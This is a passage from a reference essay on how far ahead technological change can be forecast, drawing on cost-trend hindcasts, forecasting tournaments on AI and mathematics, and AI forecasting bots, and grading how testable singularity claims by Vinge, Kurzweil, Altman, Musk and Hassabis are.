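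The model helps explain why steady exponential trends are among the easier things to forecast. The following derivation is this reference's own and ignores the link between good years. Let μ be the yearly fall in the logarithm of the cost and K the size of a typical shock. The expected squared error is K²(τ + τ²/m) for someone who extends the trend and K²τ + μ²τ² for someone who predicts no change. With "no change" as the baseline,

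skill = 1 − (1 + τ/m) ÷ (1 + τμ²/K²)

This is positive whenever μ is larger than K/√m, whatever the lead time. If extrapolating the trend beats a forecast of "no change" at one year, it will also do so at 20 years. Skill rises with lead time because the errors of the "no change" forecast grow faster than those of the trend forecast. Solar panels became about 10 percent cheaper a year, with shocks of about 15 percent. With the 33 years of data that Farmer and Lafond had, skill is 29 percent at one year and 84 percent at 20.

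One of their results supports the premise that errors grow faster as technology speeds up. Technologies that improved faster (higher μ) also had larger shocks (higher K), with K at about 0.02 + 0.76μ. The table applies this relation to ten-year forecasts based on 16 years of data.

| Cost falls each year by | Typical error after 10 years | Skill against "no change" |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | factor of 1.15 | 62% |
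| 10% | factor of 1.5 | 86% |
| 39% | factor of 5 | 90% |

Costs that fall faster are harder to predict in absolute terms, but extending the trend also improves more on the baseline. The factor of five matters to someone setting a budget, while the improvement over the baseline matters more for judging whether a technology will become cheap at all. The relation also comes from comparing different technologies, not from following one technology as it speeds up.

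The study probably makes forecasting look somewhat easier than it was. Farmer and Lafond used the full record to decide which technologies had improved, and left out 13 that had not, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which ones to leave out. In forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, progress also tended to be slightly slower than the rule predicted. Switching to Wright's law, which ties cost to the total number of units produced so far, would not have helped much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the law's errors usually had the same direction and a similar size as those of the time trend.

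### Political forecasts over 25 years

Few long-range forecasts by people have been scored. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that old forecasts are often too vague to judge, or depend on figures that nobody kept collecting. One forecast that was precise enough to check, made in 1980, put world population at 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.2 billion, so the forecast was only 2 or 3 percent too high, but a single example shows little about long-range forecasts.

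A better record comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to make forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They forecast which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored the forecasts after the last ones came due in 2022. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The baseline is how often the events actually happened, which nobody could have known at the time.

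| Topic and lead time | Baseline | Specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation still did far better than the baseline on 25-year forecasts. On borders, specialists did no better than other forecasters, and forecasters' improvement over the baseline fell from about a third at five years to only an eighth at 25. The prediction horizon for both topics therefore seems to be longer than 25 years.

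Tetlock and colleagues also extended the curves, projecting that forecasts about borders would become no better than a coin toss after a little more than 50 years, while the proliferation specialists would still beat a coin toss after 100. This projection extrapolates a long way from three lead times, and a coin toss is easy to beat when events are rare.

They chose slowly changing subjects to give the forecasters a chance of being right, and concede they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. The results show that forecasts on some subjects can be useful 25 years ahead, but not whether that range has shrunk, because the two rounds were only nine years apart and the scores combine them.

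### What forecasters expected of AI

Forecasts about AI have had a much worse record in recent years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on the risks in question and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. Answers are now known for 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they gave to what actually happened in AI:

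| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. But both overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. The groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 or $3.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50. A general tendency to underestimate fast change does not explain these errors.

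Across all the questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Even the group's median forecast did not beat the trend rule. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or variables that change slowly, but it also means that people sometimes made less accurate forecasts than they could have with the information they had.

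The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys several hundred specialists. In April and May 2026 it asked for forecasts of the longest software task, measured in human working time, that an AI model would complete on 80 percent of attempts by the end of the year. (METR's time horizons discussed earlier use 50 percent.) The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

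An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's original estimate. The more recent doubling time of under four months would have given more than six hours. The panel may have expected a slowdown or relied on an outdated trend.

An error of this kind is not unusual for something that grows so fast. METR's time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards, so anyone who extended the old rate for one year of the faster period was too low by a factor of 3.3. If Farmer and Lafond's relation between the speed of growth and the size of shocks holds for threefold annual growth, which is somewhat faster than anything in their sample, a typical error one year ahead is a factor of about 2.6, only a little smaller than the actual error.

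Surveys of AI researchers have erred in the same direction. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median forecast was that AI would take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, but it took about ten. The median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2060 in their 2022 survey and 2047 in their 2023 survey. Neither forecast can be checked yet, but one that moves 13 years in one year cannot be a reliable guide to the decade in which something will happen.

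Forecasters have not always expected too little: Good expected his ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

### The mathematics of 2026

The clearest forecasting failure so far is in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved in about six months, during a wave of results from AI. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. A forecaster who relied on the historical rate would have expected fewer than one in six months, but the actual rate was more than 60 times higher than expected.

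This is the more serious kind of breakdown described earlier, in which past frequencies stop being a guide. The old record was useless for predicting the number of results, but it would have predicted the mix of results nearly correctly. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives a similar share of counterexamples, 78 of 372, for the results OpenAI released in October.

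The best forecasts made beforehand concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Only one had been solved by the start of 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's AI model Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) also reports that he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a solution to a third that month.

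In August and September 2025, LEAP had asked 277 experts whether AI would solve one of these problems or give substantial help. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median probabilities of 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, did not expect a solution soon either:

- clearthis and Caracoa, in *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, asked about the period before July 2025. The 73 forecasters gave a median of 1 percent, and they were right that it would not happen by then.
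- A question that opened in 2024 asked when an AI would solve one independently and have the result published in a journal. The median date in January 2025 was December 2033, according to Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). By June 2026, Metaculus showed December 2035.
- In November 2025, a list of related questions shown with one by the user isinlor (2020) gave September 2031 for the next solution by anyone, as the median of 61 forecasters.

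So the median forecast date on the 2024 question moved later by two years in the eighteen months before the wave of results. Only 14 to 18 people had answered the question at these dates, and its criteria are strict enough to exclude a proof by a mathematician working with Claude.

Some people did expect it. LEAP's report mentions that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2025 that his company was within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. But that June, the president of the Clay Institute said that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about them. In December 2025, AGI Friday's *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall* said it was a matter of time before mathematics fell to AI. When AI had solved only a few minor open problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* considered it likely that AI would soon solve problems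 no human had.

After a surprise, one can always find someone who expected it, so these examples prove little by themselves. The spread of answers within LEAP is better evidence because the institute recorded it in advance. A quarter of the experts gave at least an even chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10 percent or less. The optimists pointed to the Olympiad medals and how easily a computer can check a proof. Many pessimists thought the problems needed conceptual breakthroughs beyond current AI. The evidence for a better forecast was therefore available in 2025, but the typical expert gave it too little weight.

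Mathematicians' reactions to the October results also show that people can understand a result they did not predict. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that he had considered one of the results "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer had not foreseen the proofs but could recognise how they worked, and was stunned to find a favourite trick of his own in the solutions to two very different problems.

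### Forecasters with and without AI

The forecasters discussed so far were all people or simple statistical rules. AI systems have now nearly caught up with the best human forecasters, at least on short questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters at Metaculus. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

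| Round | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest difference is far too small to be statistically significant, and four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches much the same conclusion as Wilson on a separate test. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says that this was probably true then but no longer is.

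People who adopt better tools may keep their horizon while others lose theirs, and AI forecasters could be such a tool. The scores cannot yet show this because they compare bots with people, and the gap could close even if both were getting worse at predicting the world. Wilson's comparison also does not test people and bots working together.

The questions also have short lead times. In the spring round, Metaculus (2026) scored 297 questions about events between January and May. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that such short lead times limit what anyone can conclude. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, but the objection is correct. Forecasters of this kind have existed for less than ten years, so they have no ten-year record.

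### Bias, harder questions and short records

Poor scores can have causes other than a shrinking horizon, and bias is the most important in the case of AI. Tetlock and colleagues use a standard formula that helps to separate the two:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. Uncertainty depends only on how common the events are. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. The proliferation specialists had a calibration error of 0.002, an uncertainty of 0.078 and a resolution of 0.046, which gives a score of 0.034. The other forecasters had almost the same calibration error but only half the resolution.

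Suppose forecasters give 10 percent to each of 100 advances in AI, of which 40 happen, and 2 percent to each of another 100, of which 10 happen. Their skill is −14 percent compared with always predicting the overall frequency of 25 percent, even though they correctly rated the first group as more likely. If they learned from their record and said 40 and 10 percent instead, their skill would be 12 percent. Negative skill therefore doesn't show that forecasters are past their horizon. A loss of foresight would reduce resolution, which is how well forecasts separate more likely advances from less likely ones, and adjusting the percentages this way could not restore it.

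The tournament results on AI look like bias, since all four errors are in the same direction. But four outcomes are too few to measure resolution, and a single cause, faster progress in AI than people expected, may have produced all four errors. It is also unclear how much forecasters should correct for this apparent bias. Someone who doubled every forecast of progress after 2025 would do badly if growth slowed.

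Changes in the questions can also look like changes in skill. Tournament organisers avoid questions with obvious answers, and researchers replace tests with harder ones as AI systems master them. Selection had a large effect on the mathematics results. OpenAI's model solved 45 percent of the problems in an earlier announcement, but Leech and colleagues put the October results at 372 out of about 4,000, or 9 percent. The model had not become worse, but anyone applying the first rate to the larger set would have overestimated the results fivefold. Counts of solved problems can also mislead, because a problem may be marked as solved long after someone solves it. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website changed 111 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but some of them had been solved years before.

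A question's exact wording can even make a forecast score well when the event itself was a surprise. LEAP's question followed the rules of the Clay Institute, which recognises a solution only when two years have passed since its publication. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only 2 percent for 2027 because of this rule. He will get an excellent score for that date, although a proof arrived in 2026. He gave 40 percent for 2030, twice the panel's median, and thought that the two-year rule might have lowered the other forecasts. Part of the panel's apparent error may therefore come from reading the rules correctly.

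The records are also too short. The 2022 tournament has 38 answers so far. In the earlier Brier example, 200 questions gave an estimate of skill with a standard error of about six percentage points. By the same calculation, an analyst would need roughly 1,200 independent questions from each of two decades to have a good chance of detecting a fall in skill from 30 to 20 percent between them.

Rare events make the problem worse, because forecasters who dismiss them score better until one happens. In 1997 Tetlock's proliferation specialists gave lower probabilities of nuclear war than the other forecasters did, and so far they have scored better. A war within ten years would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists a score of 0.85 on that question and the others 0.73, where lower is better.

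### Records that would decide the matter

The quickest improvement would be to group hindcasts like Farmer and Lafond's by decade and check whether errors at the same lead time have grown. The comparison would have to use the same technologies in every decade, because many of their chemical series end in the early 1970s and much of their computer hardware data is later. This would test whether costs have become harder to predict, but not whether people can foresee how cheaper technology affects society.

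To test this, researchers would need to ask identically worded questions every year, at lead times of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 years. The questions could cover life expectancy and the other lasting subjects mentioned earlier. Three kinds of forecaster could answer them: people without AI, people with the best AI available that year, and one AI model that never changes but receives current news. If the unchanged model did worse each year, the world would be getting harder to predict. If the scores of people with AI held steady over the same years, better tools would be making up for the added difficulty.

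Researchers would also need to record how fast each field was changing, to compare fields as well as decades. If errors grow in step with the pace of technology, the horizon should shrink most where the pace has risen most, and stay about the same in fields such as demography. The premise that errors grow this way would be wrong if five-year forecasts in the fastest fields stayed as accurate through a decade in which the pace quadrupled.

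Parts of such a record already exist. LEAP has begun to repeat questions, and the next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. Those forecasts were made eight years ahead by people whose two- and three-year forecasts have already been scored. Comparing the scores will show how fast their skill declines with lead time, but only a second tournament with the same questions could show whether the decline is getting steeper.

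## How precisely published claims are stated

Even a perfect record of forecasts could not refute a claim whose author never specified what should go wrong. Take an invented example: "Exponential progress in AI will soon carry us past a point where nobody can foresee the future." Whether this can fail depends on the answers to six questions. Each one that the author leaves open provides an escape later:

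1. Which quantity grows? If chips stop improving, the author can point to algorithms instead.
2. By what curve? If growth is slow for a decade, the steep part can still lie ahead.
3. What threshold matters? Once an AI system passes one test, people can choose a harder or an easier one.
4. Whose judgement fails? If experts forecast well, the author can say he meant the general public, or people without AI.
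5. On which questions? The author can dismiss good forecasts about energy use as unimportant.
6. By what date? "Soon" never expires.

If each of the six questions has only two acceptable answers, the sentence has 64 versions. If each version had a 5 percent chance of seeming true by luck, independently of the rest, there would be a 96 percent chance that at least one seemed true. Real versions overlap, so the true figure is lower, but an author who can choose among them afterwards is still hard to prove wrong.

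The table gives this reference's own grades for seven statements. "Yes" means people who disagree about the singularity could agree on what the author meant and how to check it. "Partly" means the author names something but gives no way to recognise it.

| Statement | Quantity | Curve | Threshold | Whose judgement | Which questions | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
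| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Altman, June 2025 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Musk, January 2026 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Hassabis, May 2026 | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Altman, July 2026 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Altman, December 2026 | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |

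Dates get the best grades. None of the statements fully answers the fifth question, which matters most for a claim about prediction.

### Vinge's range of dates

Vinge gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for 30 years. A forecast that always puts the event 30 years away can never be proved wrong. In 1993 Vinge wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030", and in 2003 he still thought the range reasonable.

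Vinge's word "surprised" doesn't specify a probability. If he gave his range a 90 percent chance, his Brier score will be 0.01 if superhuman intelligence arrives within that range and 0.81 if it doesn't. At 70 percent, the scores would be 0.09 and 0.49, so he risked a much worse score in either case.

Vinge's threshold is much less definite than his range of dates. One of his four routes to superhuman intelligence is a computer interface so intimate that "users may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent", but he did not say who decides what is reasonable. He also thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. By that standard the event happened before his range began, but it has not happened yet if the standard is outperforming people at every intellectual task. Because the threshold is unclear, his supporters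 and critics may both be able to say in 2031 that they were right.

Vinge wrote that "our old models must be discarded" but didn't name a model or a question that it used to answer. One related claim can be tested. He expected the event that sets off the runaway to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers involved. Someone could ask researchers every month how likely they think such an event is within a year. If they gave it a high probability just before it happened, Vinge would be wrong.

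### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's statements are the most precise of the seven, and the dates he gave for some of them have passed. In the 2005 chapter that The Kurzweil Library reproduces, he predicted that supercomputers would have enough power to emulate human intelligence by the end of that decade. He estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and the fastest supercomputer reached that speed in 2011, a year late. In 2003, he predicted that drugs allowing people to eat as much as they like without gaining weight would be available in five to ten years, but none was on sale by 2013.

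Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the power of information technologies was doubling about every year. His book *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after adjusting for inflation. That is 13.5 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 16 months. Yearly doubling would have given a 262,000-fold increase, so by this measure progress was about four and a half years behind the pace he had described. He still concludes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". He can therefore keep his dates despite a sizable error in the trend he derives them from.

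Kurzweil's 2005 prediction for 2029 was that computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Whether a machine passes depends heavily on the rules, since chatbots already fool many people in short conversations. Kurzweil had specified most of the rules in 2002, when he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000, payable to charity, that a machine would pass by 2029. They agreed on written rules for the judges and the length of the interviews. According to JD Supra, Kurzweil's newer book requires human-level AI to match the top experts in every field. An AI system might pass the test in the bet without meeting this standard.

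The prediction for 2045 is vaguer. In 2005 Kurzweil defined the singularity as a period in which technology changes so fast that "human life will be irreversibly transformed", a description that also fits the spread of farming. The 2024 version is easier to check, because it requires that people be able to expand their brains with artificial neurons in the cloud by 2045. Kurzweil told Science Friday that he was sticking with 2045, but the book's introduction gives "around 2045", and Nautilus reports his date as some time in the 2040s, which would allow him almost five more years.

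In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the singularity would be a rupture only from "the perspective of unenhanced biological humanity". In 2024 he wrote that he uses the word singularity as a metaphor for our inability to comprehend the change "with our current level of intelligence", and that we will enhance our minds quickly enough to adapt. This implies a test, because people with enhanced minds in 2045 should understand their world much better than people without them. But he does not say what unenhanced people will be unable to understand, so nobody could write the test questions.

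### Altman's "The Gentle Singularity"

In June 2025 Altman made two dated forecasts of AI capabilities. One was that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". The mathematical proofs of 2026 fit this well. However, the Go-playing program AlphaGo had already found new strategies in 2016, so on a loose reading the forecast was true before he made it.

Altman's other forecast was that robots able to carry out real-world tasks "may" arrive in 2027. Factory robots have done this since the 1960s. He presumably meant robots that can handle many different tasks in unfamiliar places, but he didn't write that. The forecast also cannot be wrong, because it says only that the robots "may" arrive.

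His description of the next decade is just as hard to prove wrong, because almost any decade would fit one of its two statements. He wrote that "in the most important ways, the 2030s may not be wildly different", and then that in other very important ways they are "likely going to be wildly different from any time that has come before".

Sam Altman was more specific than Vinge or Kurzweil about what people would struggle to foresee. He wrote in 2025 that it was hard to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035, so his claim is about discoveries and has a lead time of ten years. He also expected that living through the change would probably feel "impressive but manageable", so he was not predicting that people would be unable to keep up. A yearly survey could check whether people find the change manageable.

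### The statements of 2026

Elon Musk has said that the singularity has begun, but he has also described its main feature, AI surpassing human intelligence, as still to come. On 7 January 2026 LaPresse (2026) quoted him as saying "we have entered the technological singularity" and reported that he described it as the irreversible moment when AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence. Two weeks later he told an audience in Davos that AI could surpass human intelligence as early as 2026, according to *Musk forecasts AI-driven economic boom, predicts machines may outthink humans by 2026* (Umeh, 2026). The headline of Ma (2026), *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, identifies a website that opened around the end of that month as the "beginning" of the singularity.

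Musk's dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, have also moved. In April 2024, Fortune (2024) noted that he had previously expected AGI in 2029 but was now forecasting AI smarter than people by the next year. Electrek (2026) adds that he changed the date to 2026 when 2025 ended without AGI. *Elon Musk's vision of the future*, a more sympathetic assessment from the business school CEIBS, finds him highly perceptive about whether something will happen but too optimistic about when. The praise for his perceptiveness carries less weight than the criticism of his timing, because a forecast with no final deadline has unlimited time to come true.

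Demis Hassabis closed Google's developer conference in May by saying that we are at "the foothills of the singularity". He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that by singularity he means "the era that we're in", although "foothills" suggests that it is still ahead. A few days later he told a Stanford audience that he meant the era around the arrival of AGI, which he expected in 2030, give or take a year, according to McDowell's (2026) transcript. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) similarly reports that he expects it in four years or even sooner. The testable part of his claim is therefore a date for AGI, although he would still have to say which tests an AGI must pass.

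Hassabis also came close to stating a prediction horizon. He told the students what AI would do for them over the next ten years and added that it was "hard to predict beyond that". Ten years from 2026 is 2036, at least five years after his date for AGI, so he apparently does not think AGI's arrival makes all prediction impossible. Asking him again in 2030 would show whether his horizon stays ten years ahead or remains at 2036.

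Altman's statements about the singularity cannot all be true of one event. He said humanity was "past the event horizon" in June 2025 and "in the singularity" in July 2026, but in a podcast released on 6 December he said it was "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. Between these statements, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported his prediction that AI would surpass human intelligence by 2030, in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*. Vinge defines the singularity by the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, so by his definition Altman's July claim was premature.

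*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) quotes July remarks in which Altman did not define "singularity". He said only that this was the moment he and his colleagues used to talk about at lunch. Journalists supplied their own definitions. ABC News described a threshold at which the technology can improve itself, while Sanders described a turning point at which AI goes beyond human control and comprehension.

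In the December interview, Altman said he wanted governments to limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence, so that people can still understand the future and "make good predictions" about it. This ties the breakdown of prediction to the gap between machine and human intelligence, not to a date. He thought the limit need not be permanent, because people will get smarter too. He did not say how large a gap is too large, or which predictions would fail.

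In the same interview, he also said he could not make a confident prediction about 2029, only three years away, yet he expected people in 20 or 30 years to be amazed at how badly we live now, and he expected the common cold to disappear. These positions are compatible if he can predict human welfare much further ahead than he can predict the abilities of AI models. Testing that claim would require two separate sets of questions, one on each subject.

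Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "the AI exponential" to "the singularity". His term describes a curve without specifying a threshold. Anthropic does specify a threshold when it says that Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. That claim would be easier to test than any statement about the singularity if Anthropic replaced "soon" with a year and specified how to count the research.

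Critics have not always been more precise. The University of Sydney (2026), replying to Altman, starts from the premise that the term "has a precise meaning". It takes that meaning from Vinge, for whom machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, improves itself, and triggers an acceleration that people can no longer predict or control. The article then objects to the word "surpass", under a heading about a ladder that doesn't exist. If there is no ladder of intelligence, the definition has no clear threshold and is not precise. The article also objects that AI models do not change their own internal settings while running, and that every improvement still belongs to a process that people start. This objection is more useful because both facts could change, and observers would be able to tell if they did.

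### The case for vague claims and Vinge's symptoms

A vague word can be useful before anyone knows how to measure what it refers to. The botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909 without saying what a gene was made of, and biologists took more than forty years to find the structure of DNA. Nobody in 1993 had tests that could compare a computer's general ability with a person's, so Vinge could not have set a numerical threshold. Hassabis said he chose his words for a practical reason, which is that he thinks society has little time to prepare and needs to hear that.

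This is a reasonable defence of a metaphor when it is first used, but a weaker one after 33 years. Breeders could also already test predictions about Johannsen's word by counting how often a trait appeared in the next generation, whereas "singularity" has no comparable test.

Vinge tried to supply observations of this kind. He liked to think in scenarios, partly because they suggest what to watch for. He described three main symptoms in 1998, after commentators invited by Hanson had questioned Vinge's definition.

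One was "true, persistent technological unemployment (not just job slots moving to new sectors)". The words in brackets make this fairly specific by excluding ordinary layoffs. ABC News mentions thousands of recent job cuts that companies blame on AI, but American employers lay off more than a million people in a normal month, and most find other work. Vinge gave no rate or duration. A usable version might require that the share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs fall for five years in a row while output per person keeps rising.

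Another symptom Vinge listed was that the most effective research organisations would no longer suffer "crippling shortages" of scientists, engineers and other people who speed up growth. He did not explain how to recognise a crippling shortage, and a recession could also end one. The evidence so far suggests that the shortages have not ended. Axios reports that people still choose the research goals and check the results, and that companies still compete for well-known researchers. A better measure would be whether a laboratory that stopped hiring could keep up its pace of discovery.

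The third was a change in how engineers build large systems. Vinge expected progress to stall if they kept to deterministic methods, but he thought the singularity was likely if they turned to methods that resemble biology. In that case, he thought the most powerful systems might in ten or fifteen years "best be described in animal (or at least biological) terms". This was his best forecast, and within that period, in 2012, a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Such networks, which are loosely modelled on the brain and trained instead of programmed rule by rule, now dominate AI.

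Vinge's 1993 essay lists weaker signs, including that radical ideas would quickly become commonplace and that other artists would share the difficulties of science-fiction writers. Someone could have reported these signs in almost any decade.

Vinge also named signs that would suggest the singularity was not coming, which few later writers have done. One was hardware improvements leveling off in the early 2000s. Another was a series of failures in large software projects, but he admitted that some would happen anyway, so they are weak evidence. For example, if such failures had a 90 percent chance of happening if no singularity were coming and a 60 percent chance if one were, seeing them would multiply the odds against a singularity by only 1.5.

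All of these symptoms concern the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Economists could correctly forecast lasting unemployment, so observing it would not show that forecasters' judgement had failed. To show that, Vinge would have needed a symptom such as declining accuracy among professional forecasters.

### A version that could fail

The table turns Vinge's claim into one that could fail. The numbers are this reference's own, and Vinge never proposed them.

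| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which quantity? | The length of software task, in human working time, that the best AI system completes on half of its attempts |
| What curve? | Exponential, doubling at least every seven months from 12 hours in February 2026 |
| What threshold? | 2,000 hours, about a working year |
| Whose judgement? | The median forecast of 50 people with outstanding forecasting records, using any AI available to the public |
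| Which questions? | 1,200 yes-or-no questions: whether each of 30 statistics, such as life expectancy, energy use and employment, will rise by more than a stated amount within a year in each of 40 countries |
| What date? | 31 December 2030 |

The panel makes two sets of one-year forecasts with the same wording, one on 1 July 2027 for 1 July 2028 and the other on 1 July 2030 for 1 July 2031. The baseline is how often each statistic rose by the stated amount in a year between 2000 and 2026. The claim is that the panel will beat this baseline by at least 20 percent in 2028 but will not beat it in 2031, because the second set is for a date past the threshold.

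If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every seven months, it will reach 2,000 hours in the middle of 2030, or in the middle of 2028 if it doubles every four months. The dates given in the earlier forecasts therefore fall around or before the time systems reach that threshold. Testing the claim would be expensive, because someone would have to build tasks that long and pay experts to complete them, and the claim has not passed the test if nobody runs it.

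With 1,200 independent questions, the standard error of the panel's skill would be about 2.4 percentage points. But unemployment in neighbouring countries tends to rise and fall together, so the real uncertainty is larger, and a cautious threshold for rejecting the claim would be skill above 10 percent in 2031. The claim would also be wrong if AI systems had not reached 2,000 hours by the end of 2030, or if the panel's skill in 2028 was already too low to fall meaningfully.

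A defender may object that these statistics miss what matters about superhuman minds. That objection is fair if the defender adds better questions before July 2027, but not if it is first raised after the panel has done well. A pandemic or a large war in early 2031 could also ruin the forecasts even if AI played no part, so a single bad year would not establish the claim. The panel would have to repeat the exercise, and someone would have to check whether the errors were largest in the fields that AI had changed the most.
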